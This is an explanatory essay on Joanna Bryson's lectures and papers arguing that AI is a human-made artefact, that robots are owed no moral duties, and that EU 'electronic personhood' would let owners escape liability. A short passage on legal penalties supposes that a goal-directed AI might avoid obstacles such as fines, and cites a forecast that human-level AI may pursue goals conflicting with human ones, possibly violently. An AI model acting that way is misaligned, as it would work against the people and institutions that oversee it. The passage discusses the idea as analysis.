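# Joanna Bryson's lectures on regulating AI as an artefact and refusing robots personhood

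## Who is Joanna Bryson, and what do her lectures argue?

Joanna Bryson is a computer scientist who works on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. She is professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, a private university of public policy in Berlin. Since the late 1990s she has argued that AI systems and robots are artefacts, things that people deliberately make, and that people therefore stay responsible for them. She opposes the idea that humans owe robots moral duties, and also opposes making robots legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for advanced robots.

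Bryson trained in both psychology and AI. Her CV, dated June 2025, lists a BA in behavioural science from Chicago (1986), an MSc in AI (1992) and an MPhil in psychology (2000) from Edinburgh, and a PhD in computer science from MIT (2001). During those years she also wrote trading software in Chicago and worked with LEGO on the programmable robot kit that became Mindstorms. After the doctorate she spent a year in a primate laboratory at Harvard, modelling how monkeys learn. She joined the computer science department at the University of Bath in October 2002 and became a reader (roughly a tenured associate professor) in 2010. She left in January 2020 and started at Hertie the following month.

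In her lectures, Bryson draws on her experience of trying to get robots working and of simulating the social life of macaques. She has also spent much time advising governments and companies. She co-wrote the UK's Principles of Robotics (2011) with thirteen others, and her speaker's biography for the software conference GOTO Copenhagen (2025) describes it as the first national AI ethics policy. In 2017 she, Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan showed in the journal *Science* that software that learns word meanings from ordinary text also learns human biases. Google appointed her to an outside advisory council on AI for 2019, then dissolved the council a week after announcing it.

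### Cog

Bryson traces her interest in ethics to Cog, a humanoid robot that did not work. A group at MIT was building it in 1993 and 1994, while she was a doctoral student there. The group gave Cog human features because it believed people would then interact with the robot more readily. Bryson described Cog to Eric Molinsky, host of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, as a torso without arms and a head with cameras for eyes. In a blog post that the Aspen Institute republished, she adds that the processors in its "brain" could not communicate with one another.

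People who came past the robot Cog told Bryson that it would be unethical to unplug it. When she replied that it was not plugged in, they said that if she did plug it in, it would be unethical to unplug it. She told them that it did not work. She was baffled, and recalls thinking that these visitors were giving a heap of parts more moral consideration than they gave homeless people. She attributed their reaction to Cog's human shape and to their having seen *Star Wars*.

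Bryson told this anecdote more than twenty years after the event, so it is limited evidence. The visitors may have been talking about the working robot that Cog was supposed to become, which would be more sensible. Still, they kept their first judgement after learning that the fact behind it was wrong. If she remembers the conversation correctly, this suggests that the robot's appearance persuaded them, since it had almost no behaviour. That is a reason to distrust people's immediate reactions to humanoid machines, but it does not settle whether another machine that worked might deserve the concern that Cog did not.

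Bryson and Phil Kime turned the experience into a six-page paper, "Just Another Artifact: Ethics and the Empirical Experience of AI", for a 1998 cybernetics congress in Namur, Belgium. It was her first publication on AI ethics, and hardly anyone noticed it. She tried again under another title, also without success, and then a third time as "Robots Should Be Slaves", which drew attention. The older phrase still appeared in later titles. She gave a 2019 talk on autonomous weapons and accountability called "Just an Artifact", and Carnegie Council published her interview for a podcast series on AI and equality as *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024).

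The contentious word in all these titles is "just". Everybody agrees that people built Cog, but Bryson also claims that a robot belongs in the same moral category as other things people build, and she needs to argue for that.

Bryson's second motive was a concern about who gets blamed. In the Aspen post, she says she began writing about ethics much more often when she came to suspect that the George W. Bush administration wanted to use the work of the roboticist Ron Arkin to push responsibility downwards. She compared this to the Abu Ghraib prison scandal, in which she believed low-ranking soldiers took the blame for policies that others had made. She worried that officials might blame robots, which would be even more convenient to blame than soldiers.

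### Agents, patients and persons

Philosophers have separate terms for the two kinds of moral status that people mistakenly give robots in these cases. A moral agent is a being that others can hold morally responsible for what it does, so someone who blames a military robot for a massacre treats it as an agent. A moral patient is a being to which others owe moral duties, a status called moral patiency, and the visitors treated Cog as one. A legal person, by contrast, is any entity, human or not, to which a legal system gives rights and duties of its own. Bryson blames much of the confusion on anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, motives or status to something that is not human.

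Four familiar cases pull these ideas apart:

- An infant is a moral patient, since its parents and everyone else owe it care, but nobody holds it responsible for biting. It is also a legal person and can, for example, inherit a house.
- An ordinary adult is a moral agent, a moral patient and a legal person all at once.
- A company is a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts and face a lawsuit. Hardly anyone thinks that it suffers when its shareholders wind it up, so it is not a moral patient. Philosophers disagree about whether the company itself is a moral agent or only the people inside it are.
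- A dishwasher is none of these things. If it floods the kitchen, the owner complains to the manufacturer. An owner who mutters that the machine hates him is anthropomorphising it, harmlessly.

Bryson classes AI with ordinary appliances such as the dishwasher. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written for lawyers, she says the term usually refers to artefacts that detect the contexts in which people might act, and sometimes to machines that also act on what they detect. This definition is so broad that a thermostat that senses the cold and turns on the boiler would seem to meet it. The breadth suits her purposes because it puts the most impressive system on a continuum with equipment that nobody pities.

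Companies are a harder comparison for Bryson's argument than dishwashers. People deliberately make companies too, yet legal systems treat them as persons. So the fact that people make robots is not a sufficient objection to giving them legal personhood.

The word "agent" can also cause confusion. In computer science it means a program that acts on its surroundings without step-by-step instructions, and Bryson has used it in this sense throughout her career; her doctoral thesis was about engineering "complex adaptive agents". Her slides for a talk in Cyprus, *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (2026), open with research from the 1990s on animals and their synthetic counterparts. She therefore accepts that AI systems act, even autonomously in an engineer's sense, but denies that they can be held accountable for their actions.

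### Three claims

Across the talks her case comes down to three claims:

1. People make AI systems and own them.
2. People should not build AI to which they would owe moral duties.
3. The law should hold people and organisations to account for what AI does, and never the machine.

The least controversial claim, about making and owning, is mostly descriptive. "No robot comes spontaneously into being," she writes in the Aspen post, adding that rich people built the robots that affect the economy. In her keynote to software developers in Copenhagen, she drew the practical consequence that anyone who builds something with AI is responsible for it. She also said that a company that cannot tell whether the outputs are acceptable should not deliver the product, according to InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026).

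Bryson's claim about duties is a recommendation that designers not build machines to which we would have obligations, rather than a prediction that such machines are impossible. If they were impossible, the advice would be unnecessary. Some of her remarks do lean towards saying that no machine could ever be a moral patient, but she told Molinsky that she can entertain the possibility of building one and has raised it in her papers.

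Bryson gives two reasons for refusing robots legal personhood, and neither depends on whether the machine has feelings. In slides on the website of the US National Academies, an advisory body on science, she argues that enforcement happens between peers and that AI cannot be a peer. In the Aspen post, she calls robot personhood a moral hazard, an arrangement that lets people act carelessly because others bear the consequences. She says it would let people "dump responsibility into a pit that you cannot sue or punish".

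Bryson tends to present all this as a single outlook, but listeners can accept parts of it and reject others. People deliberately breed, buy and own dogs, for example, yet most of us think we still have duties to them. When a dog bites the postman, the postman sues the owner. Somebody could take the same view of a future robot, giving it legal protection against cruelty and holding its owner fully liable. That person would accept what Bryson says about making and accountability but see nothing wrong with building a machine that can be wronged.

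A lawyer might also agree that nobody owes a robot anything and still want it to have the kind of legal personality a company has, as a convenient way to handle contracts and compensation. And a person who expects that nobody will be able to own some future AI might consider this an excellent reason never to build it. An objection that refutes one of Bryson's claims may therefore not affect the others, and her critics do not all dispute the same claim.

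### The talks

Joanna Bryson teaches regular classes on AI governance at Hertie, but she has made her case to outsiders in separate talks over more than a decade, not in a public lecture course. Her audiences have included Norwegian radiologists, librarians at Stanford and staff of the US Federal Reserve. The closest she has come to a series was a 2018 visit to McMaster University in Canada, for which she prepared two lectures and a breakfast talk.

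Bryson reuses material. Between March and July 2024 she gave "Intelligent Technology and Human Flourishing: The Role of Governments and Democracy" at least six times, twice in Munich on the same day. In June 2025 she reused the title of her doctoral thesis, "Intelligence by Design", for a talk in Edinburgh. A title is thus a poor guide to how new a lecture is, and anyone reconstructing her position has to work from abstracts, slides and recordings. Her *Media* page has videos from 2014 to March 2023.

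Bryson has continued to give talks since June 2025, when her CV ends. That October she gave the keynote *AI, Corporate Responsibility, and Democratic Legitimacy* at GOTO Copenhagen, where she argued against the claim that AI is too opaque to govern. She pointed out that human institutions are far more complex, yet function adequately even though no individual understands them in every detail. GOTO later released the question session as a podcast, *AI, Corporate Responsibility & Democratic Legitimacy*.

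In November 2025, Bryson spoke in Hong Kong on "The Legitimate Location, Extent, and Nature of Artificial Agency within Human Hierarchies". In her abstract, she argues that AI does not respond reliably to the incentives that justice systems use on humans (University of Hong Kong, 2025). She also argues that a bureaucracy stays honest partly because the people in it have different interests and can catch one another's corruption, so replacing enough of them with software would remove those checks. She also wrote a book chapter on human oversight for a NATO series, and her employer summarised the chapter in *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (Hertie School, 2026).

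Her most recent listed talk, *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty* (2026), for Max Planck Law, a German research network, is about how people, countries and continents depend on whoever supplies their AI. Although this is a different subject from the passers-by at MIT, she still told the audience that AI systems express capital and existing human culture, "not personality".

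The table gives ten talks. The Oxford entry has two dates because her CV and her media page differ by a day.

| Talk | Date | Venue | Main claim, from the title or abstract | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing the Intelligence Explosion: The Role of Transparency | 13 or 14 May 2014 | Oxford Martin School | Transparency can help to contain runaway AI | Video, on Bryson's media page |
| Five Reasons Not to Personify AI | 22–23 May 2017 | University of Ljubljana | People should not treat AI as a person | Video, through Bryson's CV |
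| There Is No AI Ethics: The Human Origins of Machine Prejudice | 21 September 2017 | Alan Turing Institute workshop, London | Machine prejudice comes from humans | Video, on her media page |
| Testimony on "Expanding Moral Circle: The Rights of Robots" | 13 December 2021 | UK Parliament, two all-party groups | Artefacts cannot consent | None found; text on her blog |
| AI Is Our Product: Moral, Legal, and Commercial Implications | March 2023 | European Chatbot & Conversational AI Summit | AI is a product, with consequences for morality, law and business | Video, on her media page |
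| How Consciousness Relates to Morality: When Artificial Consciousness Is Unimportant | 10–11 June 2025 | Ruhr University Bochum | Artificial consciousness does not always matter morally | None found |
| AI, Corporate Responsibility, and Democratic Legitimacy | 2 October 2025 | GOTO Copenhagen | Good engineering can make AI a means to transparency | Question session, from GOTO |
| The Legitimate Location, Extent, and Nature of Artificial Agency within Human Hierarchies | 24 November 2025 | University of Hong Kong | AI can never be responsible; it should only extend what responsible people can do | Entry on the law faculty's video site; recording unconfirmed |
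| The Limits of Artificial Agency | 2026 | AAMAS conference, Cyprus | Artificial agency has limits, in theory and in practice | None found; slides online |
| How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty | 25 September 2026 | Max Planck Law | Careless use of AI transfers power to others | None found |

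## Why does she say we should owe robots nothing?

Bryson (2010) made her moral argument most fully in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, a book chapter on artificial companions, meaning software and machines that keep people company. She argued that people should build, market and legally treat these companions as slaves, while other contributors wanted them to be friends or peers. She uses "robot" for anything artificial that turns perception into action in the real world, so the argument covers a talking digital assistant as well as a metal machine on legs.

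By "slaves" she did not mean people whom somebody owns. She meant "servants you own", and she made four claims about them:

1. Servants are useful and good to have, as long as the arrangement dehumanises nobody.
2. A robot can serve without being a person.
3. People may rightly own robots.
4. Letting people believe that their robots are persons would be wrong.

Bryson bases her argument on ownership. People design and manufacture robots and set their goals, either directly or by deciding how the machines will learn. People will own whatever they manufacture. She concludes that because nobody should own a person, nobody should manufacture one.

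Bryson also thinks that treating robots as persons takes a lot of time and money. For an individual, she would count both, along with what the person gives up for the machine and whether anyone gains overall. People have only so much attention for relationships, and she suspected that radio, television and computer games had already used up some of it. A robot friend is even more tempting because it carries no risk. Its owner can delete its memory of an embarrassing moment or switch it off at bedtime without consulting it. She admits that some people may benefit overall. Isolated old people are healthier with a dog, and a robot might do them similar good.

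Her example of the harm to institutions is a railway station without staff. It may sell tickets in more languages than a small rural station otherwise could, but when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise and find a taxi to the airport. The company has saved on wages, but passengers can now expect only what a machine can do. Since nobody mistakes a ticket machine for a person, the example shows that a company can shed responsibility without anthropomorphism. It therefore supports her views on accountability better than her fourth claim.

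### The burning building

Bryson puts the main duty on builders, who must make sure that owners owe a robot no more than the ordinary decency that makes people disapprove of taking a sledgehammer to a rare car. She says builders should back up the robot's memory continuously off-site, give it a mass-produced, interchangeable body, and avoid making it look human if they can. In her view, the robot should not suffer, and nobody should ever "hesitate an instant" over whether to save a human or a robot from a burning building.

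Suppose a care robot and its elderly owner are in a burning flat, and a firefighter can carry only one of them. If the builder has followed Bryson's specification, the robot is backed up and replaceable, so the firefighter takes the owner. To replace it, the family buys another body and spends an afternoon loading the backup and teaching the robot its way around a new flat.

If the robot had no backup, the fire would also destroy its record of years of the owner's habits and conversations, and the family would have some reason to regret leaving it. If it had a backup but could feel pain, it would lose nothing permanently, but there would still be reason to pity it because a backup wouldn't stop it from suffering in the fire.

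Most people would rescue a child from a fire before a dog without hesitating, and they still think they owe the dog something. So the fire example doesn't show that we owe robots nothing in ordinary life. Bryson needs the claim about suffering to show that.

She thinks builders can make robots to which we owe nothing, because a robot has only the goals that people give it. It cannot be frustrated unless somebody gives it a goal it cannot meet, and even then it could treat frustration as a planning problem. It could detect and report an abuser, then move away, without feeling anything. Bryson (2017) claimed "complete authorship" over such things in *Science AMA Series*, where she answered questions from the public on Reddit. She also objected to a common misreading: "my line isn't 'torture robots!'"

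### The trouble with the title

Bryson has since dropped the slogan. In *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explained that she had assumed everyone agrees humans cannot be slaves, so calling robots slaves would make it plain that they are not human. She later realised that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history, so she stopped using the line in talks. In a 2021 update, she conceded that the metaphor might now seem insane, and pointed out that electrical engineers had used it widely.

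The engineering habit explains why she chose the word but does not make it a good choice. A slave is a person treated as property, so the metaphor implies the personhood she wants to deny robots. In her chapter, she also asks whether it is wrong to dehumanise something that is not human. Defenders of slavery denied that enslaved people were fully human, and she acknowledges that this kind of history has made many people wary of calling anything inhuman.

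Even "servant" has some of the same difficulty. On the Philosophy Talk radio episode *Could Robots Be Persons?* (2022), Bryson cited Kate Devlin's writing that people prefer voice assistants to sound female because they are more comfortable telling women what to do. Bryson's chapter does not answer the empirical question of whether such metaphors make anyone treat people worse. Its title misstates her view in any case. The chapter also contains a better image, the robot as an extension of its owner's mind, which she offered to readers who would dislike having a servant at home.

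### A choice about morals and a choice about machines

In the 2010 chapter, Bryson also confuses moral agents with moral patients. She describes an AI with "moral agency" as one to which people would owe obligations, which is the definition of a moral patient. She separates the two in a later conference paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), and gives her argument a new basis. She argues that no scientist will ever discover whether AI is a moral patient, because societies make their moral systems and keep changing them. Some already give moral protection to flags and particular books. They could do the same for robots, so the useful question is whether they should and who would benefit.

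Bryson assumes that a moral system should be coherent and disturb existing norms as little as possible. She then argues that artefacts differ from natural creatures because people design them. People who wonder what they owe a whale can change how they treat it but cannot redesign it, whereas with a robot they decide both what status to give it and what sort of thing to build. She complains that philosophers had neglected the question of what to build.

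Bryson sees little benefit to humans in making AI that deserves moral concern. It would flatter its makers, and in the very long run it might be a simpler way to control a truly complex intelligence. But customers might spend on a robot what their children or parents need, and citizens might blame a robot for deaths that a politician caused. The AI loses nothing if nobody builds it, unless unbuilt things have rights. She concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

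Bryson's position is more considerate of robots than the slogan about slaves suggests. She says that her critics, Gunkel in particular, overlook her concern for the robots themselves. She doesn't want anyone to build a robot that longs for status or fears injury and humiliation, because that would be bad for the robot.

Bryson's advice to leave suffering out of robots is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral status is purely a choice. A society can decide to ignore the pain of fish, but the fish still feel it. Her advice makes sense only if suffering matters whatever a society decides. Otherwise, society could simply decline to count robots' suffering, and builders would have no reason to leave it out. Her main argument is that making AI a moral patient is intentional and avoidable. She also claims that avoiding it is the most ethical course, but grants that this is "still open to debate".

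### How she tells it to audiences

Bryson gives the same advice across her talks, but for different reasons. In the abstract for her Ljubljana talk, *Five Reasons Not to Personify AI*, Bryson (2017) says that constructing AI as a legal or moral agent is possible but "ill advised and easily avoided, at least for commercial products", which leaves room for art and perhaps for research. Her argument is more political in *Anthropomorphising AI Is an Impediment to a Stable Society*, a talk that Microsoft Research posted in August 2018. She presents anthropomorphism there mostly as an obstacle to coherent policy on AI's effects on society, and she planned to end with proposals on security and economic redistribution.

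In December 2021, Bryson spoke at the UK Parliament beside David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, and the lawyer Jacob Turner. In her published notes, *Why AI is amoral, and artefacts can't consent* (Bryson, 2021), she says that she finds the phrase "robot rights" abhorrent and normally declines events about it, but would not refuse her own country's parliament. She told the members that her case depended on whether a stable system of justice can treat a human-designed artefact as able to consent, not on whether AI is conscious.

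To explain consent, she returned to human slavery. Most moral philosophers now agree, she said, that an enslaved person could not consent to sex with a master. But people conclude from the missing consent that the master wronged the slave, so if a robot had interests of its own, its inability to consent would count against its owner too. Bryson can accept this because she advises against ever building such a robot. Her defence of the owner then depends on that advice, and the point about consent adds little.

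She had also prepared answers to two objections she expected from the other speakers, though she noted afterwards that she had guessed wrongly. The first was that people identify with AI, so refusing it moral concern would damage their capacity to do good to others. She answered that nobody identifies with web search, grammar checkers or factory robots. If people could not help identifying with some technology, they could ban it or protect it as they protect works of art. The second objection was that her outlook is culturally narrow. She replied that if everything has a soul, having one makes a robot no more like a human than like a stone.

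On Philosophy Talk, presenter Josh Landy asked Bryson why people shouldn't build a robot person and treat it as a friend instead of owning it. She replied that product safety requires companies to test and understand what they sell, so they are unlikely to make such a thing. Her reply predicted what companies would do, but Landy had asked about right and wrong. Later in the programme she gave a more direct answer. If moral concern is a finite resource, she asked, why choose to make something that uses it up, when one could make a system that has a backup and does not suffer?

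### Can builders leave suffering out?

Bryson's own remarks about clones show that a thing can be designed, made in a factory and owned, and still have interests. She classes the artificial workers of *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", and the replicants of *Blade Runner* as modified clones. Such beings would inherit apes' trouble with subordination, so owning them would be unethical and would damage them permanently. If the owner of an ordinary robot does it no wrong, that is because the robot has no interests.

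In 2016 Bryson thought designers had already shown that they could build AI that doesn't suffer. Many AI systems acted on their own initiative, she wrote, "and none of them suffer". She offered no test for this. She also wrote that people could stay agnostic about whether AI has qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a burn hurts. That agnosticism is hard to reconcile with certainty that these systems don't suffer, unless suffering depends on how a machine's motivation works, which an engineer could inspect.

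Bryson told Philosophy Talk that a programmer could give a robot a number recording how long it has been alone, but the number would have none of the force that isolation has for a social animal. She told Carnegie Council that solitary confinement counts as torture for people, and that guppies, dogs and sheep will also do almost anything to stay with the group. A robot can produce the sentence "I don't like to be alone" because humans have written such things, even though it has no such aversion.

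That is persuasive for a robot whose motives somebody wrote by hand, but less so for a system that learned them. "Complete authorship" is the wrong description of how a language model is made. Its developers choose its data, its general structure and a score for it to improve, and then an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers to raise the score. Nobody picks the internal states that result. If something that works like distress happened to help the score, training could produce it without anyone intending it, though this is only a possibility.

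Bryson's partial answer in her paper is that neural networks hide nothing morally important, because the principles of optimisation behind them are well understood. This seems right as a claim about responsibility, since the developer chose to run the process and should answer for what it produces. But understanding the process doesn't tell us whether the resulting system can feel pain, since biologists understand natural selection very well and still disagree about which animals feel pain.

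The definition of an artefact that she gave Parliament raises the same problem. It includes robots whose developers used machine learning but excludes cross-breeding and genetically modified organisms, so dogs don't count. Yet a breeder who selects the friendliest puppies for twenty generations is doing something similar to a developer whose software selects for a high score. But breeders start with animals that can already feel, while a network starts as random numbers. This difference favours Bryson, because anyone who thinks a network has come to suffer needs to explain how.

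### Gunkel and the case for asking

Gunkel and Bryson have disputed this for years on good terms. With Steve Torrance, they edited the proceedings of a 2012 symposium on the subject, in which the three joke about the symposium's "climactic shoot-out". In a conference paper on robots that provide care, Gunkel complains that researchers ask at length what the machines will do to patients but hardly ever ask what standing the machines have. In a podcast interview transcribed on Podchaser, he gives the example of a dog. Nobody blames the dog for barking at the postman, but the postman can wrong the dog by kicking it. A machine might likewise be something people can wrong even though they can't blame it.

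This objection succeeds against much of what Bryson says about responsibility. Gunkel also shares her view that people construct moral status, but they disagree about what to do next. Some owners hold funerals for robot dogs. Someone who thinks that moral standing grows out of relationships could see the start of such a relationship there. Bryson sees customers whom a manufacturer can exploit, and she distrusts intuitions that a plush toy can trigger. I think most readers would agree that she has the better argument, at least where a company has designed the toy to be loved.

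The objection Bryson rates highest, argued by Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby, is that someone who mistreats a thing that resembles a human may go on to treat humans or animals worse. Her remedy is again to design robots differently, so that they do not look deceptively human and anyone concerned can find out how they work. People could then enjoy a robot as they enjoy a film character, whom they can weep over while knowing there is a script. If the remedy fails, the objection supports rules about how people behave around robots, but it still does not show that anyone owes the robot anything.

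### If nobody can tell

Researchers who take AI welfare seriously worry about the machine itself. The Sentience Institute, which studies how societies extend moral concern, argues that extending it to sentient AI may be important for preventing suffering on a large scale. Bryson would answer that nobody should build sentient AI. But builders can follow that rule only if they can tell when an AI is sentient, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that they will be able to.

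Schwitzgebel, who has a book on AI rights forthcoming, expects that within five to thirty years an AI system may claim to feel as much as any human does. He argues in UCR Magazine's *Does AI Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) that millions of people will believe it, millions will think it a trick, and nobody will be able to say who is right. Treating such a system as property would risk enslaving something that feels, while treating it as a person would raise the question of which rights to give a being that can split and merge. He cites a survey of about 580 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The survey shows that many people in the field do not share Bryson's confidence, but it is not evidence that conscious AI will arrive, especially as Schwitzgebel thinks nobody has a satisfactory definition of consciousness.

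Bryson's usual reply is that consciousness is the wrong thing to look for. She told Philosophy Talk that if consciousness means being able to report on one's own states, computers have more of it than humans because they have complete access to their memory, and that this changes nothing morally. But Schwitzgebel means experiences such as the pain in a toe, and access to memory is irrelevant to those. When the conversation turned to machines that experience pain, she said she thought them impossible, a much stronger claim than her papers make.

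Bryson now gets letters almost every week from people who believe their chatbot is sentient. *Sense of sentience* (Bryson, 2025), her open reply, tells them that they are losing their individuality by depending on a company's product. The company trains a model on a vast amount of human writing, pays people to make it polite and humanlike, and adjusts its output using what it knows about each user. "Your" AI is therefore a small interface to an animated library that millions of others also use, and part of what you see in it is your own reflection.

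This is a good answer to someone who thinks a unique friend has become conscious inside an app. It explains why the friend seems to suit the user so well and why its claims to have feelings prove so little. It does not settle whether the shared model underneath has any experiences. Bryson's main concern in the letter is what happens to the person writing to her.

Her 2016 paper includes a plan in case she is wrong. Some theorists hold that the intelligence people want may be impossible without pain and social striving. Bryson saw no evidence for this, but if anyone demonstrated it, she wanted society to stop, take advice and work out new laws and norms before deciding what to permit. If Schwitzgebel is right, nobody may be able to demonstrate it, and builders could go on making such systems without her plan ever taking effect.

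## Why does she think electronic personhood would fail?

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider new laws for robots, including one that would make some of them legal persons. In paragraph 59 of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members listed the options they wanted the Commission to study:

- compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, which producers or owners would buy as drivers do for cars
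- a compensation fund, which would also pay for damage that no insurance covered
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance
- either one fund for all smart autonomous robots or a separate one for each category
- a public register that linked each robot to its fund
- in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused

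Members worried about robots that learn from their own experience. Under the existing rules, victims could recover their losses if they could trace the harm to a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it, or if they could prove that a product was defective. But a robot that learned might do something nobody had programmed or expected, and the victim might then have no one to sue. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because no human seems fairly answerable for the harm.

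An earlier version of the text declared the ordinary liability rules insufficient. In the final recital on robot autonomy, members only asked whether they were sufficient. They also acknowledged that the law could hold manufacturers or owners strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, and that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

The European Parliament's resolution, *Civil law rules on robotics*, was not binding. Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, so it could only ask the Commission to draft some. The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

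Bryson had opposed the idea before the vote. In November 2016 she gave a talk at the Parliament, "Artificial Intelligence versus Legal Persons", on a panel with Mady Delvaux, the member responsible for drafting the report. Bryson later told Philosophy Talk that the proposal appealed to transhumanists, who hoped that people could create, or become, a better kind of being, and to car makers, who wanted to limit their liability while they competed with companies such as Google and Apple.

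### What a legal person is

Bryson made her legal case in a 2017 paper, "Of, for, and by the people: the legal lacuna of synthetic persons", written with the law professors Mihailis Diamantis of Iowa and Tom Grant of Cambridge. On her blog, she says they influenced it far more than she did.

Bryson and her two co-authors begin by conceding that a legislature could make a robot a legal person if it wanted to. Legal personality is a fiction, in the sense that the law treats something as a person because this is useful, whatever the thing is really like. Legal systems have given this status to companies and idols, and have denied it to human beings. The case for electronic personhood therefore depends on whether it would serve the purposes of the law, not on whether robots are really people or how clever they are. They think those purposes are to advance the interests of existing legal persons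 and to enforce serious moral rights, with human rights taking priority when equally serious rights conflict. They admit that this is speciesism, but see no moral duty to robots that would outweigh it.

A legal person can also have some rights and duties without having others. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person mainly so that nobody could own it. American companies have nearly all the constitutional rights that people have, but they cannot refuse to incriminate themselves. A parliament that declared robots to be persons without specifying their rights and duties would leave the courts to guess which ones it meant.

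The Bank for International Settlements, which seven countries founded by treaty in 1930, shows how unclear the status of a new kind of legal person can be. It was both a company limited by shares and a person under international law. Some of those involved doubted that this was legally possible, so they also gave the bank a status in Swiss law, although Swiss law did not govern it for its most important purposes. In 2002 arbitrators had to go back to the international agreements to confirm what kind of legal person it was.

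Finally, a right that exists in law may not be enforceable in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect and lets anyone in the country sue on its behalf. In 2011 private citizens used this rule to stop a provincial government from widening a road that was damaging a watershed. Without the rule the right would have been worthless, because a river can't sue for itself.

A legal person's duties can also be empty if no one can enforce them. The International Court of Justice advised in the late 1940s that the United Nations could bring claims against states. More than half a century passed before anyone affirmed that the UN must also answer for its own breaches, and Bryson and her co-authors say there is still no reliable way to sue it.

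### Persons without money, persons nobody can sue

Bryson and her co-authors predict from these precedents that electronic persons could fail in two ways. Some would be "accountable but unfunded" and others "fully-financed but unaccountable".

The paper's example of the first failure is the International Tin Council, which a group of states used to try to corner the world tin market. It borrowed heavily, the price of tin collapsed, and it could not pay. Its creditors sued the member states in England, but in 1989 the House of Lords ruled that the states owed them nothing, because the contracts were with the council. Calling the council "accountable" is an overstatement, because the creditors could not sue it in an English court either. The paper's example of the opposite failure is the UN, which has money but is very hard to sue.

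An electronic person could fail in either way. Its maker might put money in an account for it, but once the account was empty, victims would have no other recourse. Courts have other ways to deal with a human who can't pay, from an apology to prison. They can sometimes hold a company's owners liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they rarely do. If nobody was directing the robot, there might be no one behind it to hold liable.

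All these precedents involve organisations run by humans, so they show that new kinds of legal person cause trouble but don't prove that electronic persons must do so. Bryson and her co-authors accept that very careful planning might produce a way to hold robots accountable, but on her blog Bryson says that there is no way to do this.

### Would a robot mind being punished?

Bryson thinks electronic personhood would fail because legal penalties would not deter a robot. She writes that the law keeps order by making clear how wrongdoing will be punished, though many people think it exists to compensate victims. A court can take away a person's money, status or freedom. Anyone can write a program that prints "Don't put me in jail!", but she says nobody can program in the pervasive aversion that humans have to losing social status and years of a short life. On Philosophy Talk, she gave the example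 of witnesses in American political cases who changed their testimony when they or their children faced prison. They seemed to care more about a year or two in jail than about the lives their decisions had affected.

This is convincing for a delivery robot but less certain for an AI system that plans how to reach a goal, because such a system may have reason to avoid anything that would get in its way, including a fine. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect human-level AI to pursue goals that conflict with ours and fear that the competition could become violent. They would give such systems basic private-law rights as a foundation for further regulation, and an AI that could own property and make contracts would have something to lose.

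Bryson might reply that treating a fine as one more cost is different from dreading prison, but companies also treat fines as costs, and fines still influence them. A stronger reply is that an operator can copy an AI, restore it from a backup or change its goals, so it is unclear what punishing it would achieve. Her claim holds for the machines Parliament had in mind, but she has not shown that it holds for every possible machine.

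She also underrates compensation. If a robot breaks someone's leg, that person wants the hospital bill paid, and money from the robot's account would pay it just as well as money from anyone else. To show that electronic personhood is a bad idea, Bryson needs to explain how it would affect the robots' owners.

### A robot with a small fund

An imaginary firm, Northgate Freight, runs a heavy loading robot in a shared yard. Over its working life, the robot has a one-in-ten chance of starting a fire that would cost the neighbours €4 million. Better sensors would remove the risk for €200,000.

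If Northgate is liable for the whole loss, going without the sensors costs it €400,000 on average (a tenth of €4 million), so it buys them. If Northgate can instead register the robot as an electronic person with a €50,000 fund, and the law limits victims' claims to that fund, its average loss from claims falls to €5,000, and it can save €200,000 by leaving the sensors out. If the yard burns down, the neighbours share €50,000 and bear the other €3.95 million themselves.

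Bryson worries that electronic personhood would create a moral hazard. Some owners set up a shell company expecting it to go bankrupt, and she told Philosophy Talk that AI "would be the ultimate shell company". She also objected to reserving personhood for sufficiently complex machines, because letting manufacturers escape liability by making products that nobody can understand or predict would encourage bad products.

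### Companies are persons too

Northgate could do something very similar under existing law by putting the robot in a subsidiary with €50,000 in the bank. Limited liability exists partly so that investors can take risks without losing everything they own. If limited liability is acceptable for companies, a defender of electronic personhood can fairly ask why robots should be different.

Bryson argues that companies differ from electronic persons because they consist of people. She thinks corporate personality works only to the extent that the people who really control a company suffer when it does wrong. A subsidiary would have directors whom a court could question and, in a bad enough case, punish, but an electronic person might have none. She regards shell companies as evidence that the law has already extended personality too far. Diamantis studies how people exploit the pretence that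 companies have minds.

Her answer explains why an electronic person could be worse than a subsidiary, but it also commits her to a broader criticism of company law. Other critics of robot rights share that criticism. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) think the closest legal analogy to robot rights is corporate rights, which they treat as a warning about how the powerful escape accountability.

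### Could insurance fix it?

Parliament never proposed that robots should have tiny funds. If Northgate had to insure the robot for the full €4 million, the insurer would charge at least €400,000 without the sensors, to cover its average loss. It would charge far less with them, so Northgate would buy them. If something else went wrong, the insurer would pay the victims.

That answers the objection about victims, but only because of the insurance. Cars have compulsory insurance without being legal persons, and Parliament listed insurance and electronic personhood as separate options. It also listed limited liability for owners who contribute to a fund, which would protect Northgate without making the robot a person. Bryson's moral hazard argument is equally strong against that option.

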